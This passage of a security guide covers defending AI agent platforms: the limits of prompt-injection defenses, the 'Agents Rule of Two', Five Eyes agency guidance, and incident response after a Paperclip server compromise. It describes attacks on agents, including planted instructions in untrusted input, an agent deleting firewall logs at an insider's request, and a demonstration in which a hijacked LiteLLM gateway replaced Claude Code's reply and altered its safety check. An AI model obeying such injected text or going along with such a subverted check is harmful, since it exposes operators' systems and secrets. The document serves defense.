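SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. Developers can fix it by having the program send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database doesn't treat the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the task and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the page as untrusted, but the mark is also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

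A better-trained model or a new filter can make attacks fail more often. But if an update reduces the success rate of each attempt to 1% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 100 different texts still has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^100). Podala Narasimha cites benchmark studies in which agents remained vulnerable even with defenses built into the model, and warns that attackers can search for the cases where such defenses fail.

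Operators therefore have to limit what a successful injection can do. A useful rule is that no session should combine all three of these properties:

1. The agent reads untrusted input.
2. It has access to sensitive data or privileged actions.
3. It can communicate with the outside or change things.

Podala Narasimha credits the developer Simon Willison with popularizing the idea and Meta with formalizing it as the "Agents Rule of Two". The reasoning is that an attacker needs a way to instruct the agent, something worth taking or damaging, and a way to get the data out or do the damage. Removing any one of these greatly limits the harm.

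| Session | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outside communication or changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort public bug reports and post labels | Yes | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| Repair private code from a colleague's ticket and push the fix | No | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Analyze customers' emails beside their account records, with no network access | Yes | Yes | No | Acceptable |
| Repair private code from a public bug report and push the fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Split the task or require approval |

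Repairing code in response to public reports is a common task, but it is hard to split safely between agents. If one agent reads the report and summarizes it for a second agent that repairs the code, the summary may repeat an attacker's instructions, so the second agent is also reading untrusted input. The first agent should instead fill in a few fixed fields, such as the affected file and an error code from a known list. If the second agent needs the reporter's own words, a person should approve its changes before it pushes them.

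Memory can undermine the rule in the same way. If an agent reads a hostile page on Monday and saves a note about it, that note brings untrusted input into Tuesday's session. Operators also have to count every outside connection, including permitted code hosts and storage services, because data can leak through them.

The rule limits harm but doesn't eliminate it. In the first session, an attacker could still make the agent mislabel every report. In the third, a planted email could make the agent give the support staff a false summary.

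### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises organizations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before automating it with an agent.

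For containment, the agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems and denying agents write access to logs. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad rights so that it can install patches. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Agents should also stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

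To make agents' work reversible, organizations should keep earlier versions of each agent and be able to restore one that behaved properly. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where an error would do serious harm, for example before system resets, outgoing network connections or the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies also say that filtering an agent's inputs can only partly reduce common risks. Until standards mature, they advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

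The guidance does not estimate the time and resources these measures require. If a team's agents request 60 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, approvals alone take two hours a day. The agencies acknowledge that thorough logging produces large volumes of repetitive data. Rollback requires storing old versions and testing that they still work, and some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password, cannot be reversed.

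The guidance's largest drawback is that it would keep agents from doing some work. Read strictly, it would rule out Maya's agent, which edits private code that many companies would consider sensitive. The advice is a sensible starting point for its main readers, governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A software company can reasonably allow agents more if it keeps their changes on a working branch, where a person reviews them and can easily undo them. The agencies themselves recommend giving agents more autonomy in stages as experience with them grows. The case for following the guidance closely is strongest where harm would be permanent, such as with payments, deletions and messages to customers.

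### A Paperclip server after three weeks of exposure

Suppose a small company ran Paperclip in authenticated mode on the public internet for three weeks with default settings, and then upgraded to version 2026.416.0. During those weeks, any stranger could have used the import flaw, CVE-2026-41679, to run commands on the server. The team has seen no obvious damage.

| Item | After the upgrade | What the team has to do |
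|---|---|---|
| Creating a company by import | Closed to ordinary users | Confirm that an ordinary account gets an error |
| Open registration | Still open | Turn it off |
| Process adapter | Still runs commands on the server, by design | Limit who can configure it, or move agents to sandboxes |
| Accounts and keys an intruder made | Still valid | Revoke them |
| Companies and agents an intruder imported | Still in the database | Leave them out of the rebuilt platform |
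| Programs an intruder installed on the server | Possibly still running | Rebuild the server |
| Secrets an intruder copied | Still accepted by the services they belong to | Replace them |

Companies and agents created before the patch are the most easily overlooked. None of the changes that Layani lists for 2026.416.0 removes existing accounts, keys or companies. An intruder who imported a company before the upgrade is still a member of it. Waking an agent requires only access to its company, so the intruder can keep running commands on a fully patched server.

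The upgrade still lets members import agents into companies they already belong to. Paperclip's later limits on imports would not stop an intruder whose old agent still works.

The team should search for accounts, keys and companies that nobody recognizes, and for agents with unfamiliar commands. Finding any of these means the server is compromised, but finding none doesn't rule out a break-in, because an intruder with the server's privileges could have deleted the records. Only logs stored elsewhere, such as those of a proxy or firewall, could show that no stranger used the import route. Without such logs, the team should assume a break-in, since a working attack was public and easy to automate.

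### Cleaning up in the right order

The team should stop the agents' schedules and block all traffic to and from the server except for one connection for the investigators. Blocking only the attack's source address does little, since the intruder can use another. The team should leave the server running, because turning it off erases the memory, which may contain the intruder's programs and keys.

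Starting with this step departs somewhat from established advice. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), a joint advisory from the same five countries, recommends collecting evidence first and then acting without alerting the intruder, who might otherwise hide or do more damage. That advice suits an intruder who has spread quietly through a large network. On an agent platform, every extra hour exposes the secrets of each agent that runs, so it is usually better to cut off a single server immediately. If there are signs that the intruder has reached other systems, the team should get expert help and cut off all the affected systems together.

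The team should preserve evidence by copying the server's memory, disk and database, and by saving the logs of the proxy, the cloud account and every service the agents used. The advisory recommends keeping logs for at least a year and examining, among other things, running processes, open connections, scheduled tasks, extra login keys and scripts in temporary folders. Investigators should communicate through a channel the intruder cannot read, which rules out the company's chat if an agent on the server had access to it.

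The team should rebuild the server from a clean image with the latest version of Paperclip, not just the first one with the fix, and close registration before the server goes online. They can restore a database backup from before the exposure and add newer tasks and documents by hand, since the latest backup would bring back the intruder's accounts and agents. Someone should review every agent's command, instruction file and settings before its first run. The new server also needs a new master key, because the intruder could have read the old one.

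The team should revoke every session, board key and agent key that Paperclip issued, not only the suspicious ones. Before the upgrade, strangers could create keys for other companies' agents, so an intruder's key may belong to an agent that the team recognizes.

The team should replace every secret that the server or its agents held, including model provider keys, repository tokens and database passwords, because the intruder could have copied them. The team also needs to check less obvious places, such as logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM's developers reported that a faulty filter could write callers' keys into spending logs and monitoring data in plain text. Fixing such a fault stops new leaks, but the old logs still contain the keys.

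Replacing a stolen token does not undo what the intruder did with it. The team should check the repositories for unfamiliar changes and build workflows, and check the cloud account for new users, roles and machines. The review should cover the period from the first exposure until the team revoked the last old secret.

A compromised AI gateway requires an even wider review because it handles the model's replies. In a demonstration by Obsidian Security, researchers took over a LiteLLM gateway used by Claude Code, a coding agent, on a developer's machine. They installed code that replaced the model's reply with a command. The code also altered the agent's safety check so that the command appeared acceptable. The developer only had to type "hello" for the researchers to gain control of the machine. After a gateway break-in, the team should examine every machine whose agents used the gateway.

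### Why replacing secrets too early fails

A new secret is safe only if the intruder cannot read it. If the team puts a new repository token on the old Paperclip server, the platform will decrypt it for the next agent that needs it, and a program the intruder left behind can copy it.

The same can happen on a clean server if the team replaces secrets one at a time. Suppose the intruder has a cloud key that can read the company's secret store and a repository token that can change build workflows. On Monday the team replaces the token and puts the new one in the store. On Tuesday the intruder uses the old cloud key to read the new token. On Wednesday the team replaces the cloud key, but the intruder uses the new token to change a workflow that receives the new key, and so obtains both replacements.

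Something similar may have happened at Aqua Security, whose Trivy scanner attackers used to steal LiteLLM's upload token in March. In late February 2026, attackers stole an access token from Trivy's build system. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the developers replaced credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers kept their access. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* entry adds that the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a valid token to steal the new secrets, though it does not establish that they did.

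On 19 March, 18 days after the developers began replacing credentials, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. The developers removed it within about three hours, but on 22 March the attackers published more malicious images, which showed that they had regained access.

The safe order is to cancel every old secret before storing any new one, and to store the new ones only on the rebuilt platform. Many services let two keys work at once so that customers can routinely replace a key without an interruption, but after a break-in the overlap gives the intruder time to use the old key. The agents have to stop until the team has finished, which is a good reason to keep a list of every secret and practice replacing them.

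Copied secrets keep working while the team waits. The team can limit the damage by canceling the most dangerous ones, such as a cloud administrator's key, right after cutting off the server. Canceling a secret early is safe as long as the team does not issue a replacement yet, because the intruder has nothing new to steal. However, CISA (2020) warns that an early password reset does not ensure a fix, because the intruder probably has several credentials. The team still needs to cancel the remaining secrets.

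### Deciding what to do about each weakness

For each weakness that a patch leaves in place, the operator can go through these options in order:

1. **Remove the feature.** If nobody needs it, turn it off or block every route that leads to it. Many LiteLLM operators could do this with pass-through routes.
2. **Restrict it.** If some people need it, limit it to them and to the inputs they use. A Paperclip operator could let two people configure the process adapter and require a second person to approve each command.
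3. **Isolate it.** Assume that someone will misuse the feature anyway, and move it to a machine or sandbox with few secrets and limited egress.
4. **Monitor it.** Send an alert whenever someone uses the feature in an unusual way, and decide in advance who will respond. Monitoring is enough on its own only when the harm is slow or reversible, because an attacker can copy a key in seconds.
5. **Retire the platform.** This is the right choice if an attacker could still do harm that the operator cannot afford, or if the developers no longer fix serious flaws.

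Most intended features need a combination of restriction, isolation and monitoring. Retiring a platform means shutting down its servers, deleting old copies and canceling every key it held. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that intruders use servers that their owners began to decommission but never turned off.

If some risk remains, a named person should accept it in writing. For LiteLLM's tool servers, the record might look like this:

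| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Administrators can start programs on the gateway |
| Possible harm | Theft of all provider keys, and false replies to every connected agent |
| Controls | Two administrators with a second factor, registration routes blocked at the proxy, egress only to model providers and approved tool servers |
| Last test | 1 December: the proxy refused a registration request made with an administrator's key |
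| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Review date | 1 March, or sooner after an upgrade, a change of administrators or a reported attack |

The owner needs the authority to turn the feature off and the budget to replace it, so the role should not default to the engineer who maintains the server. Quarterly reviews suit an intended feature that changes slowly, but a flaw awaiting a fix needs weekly reviews because a patch or a public attack could appear at any time. If the review date passes without a decision, the operator should turn the feature off until the owner makes one.
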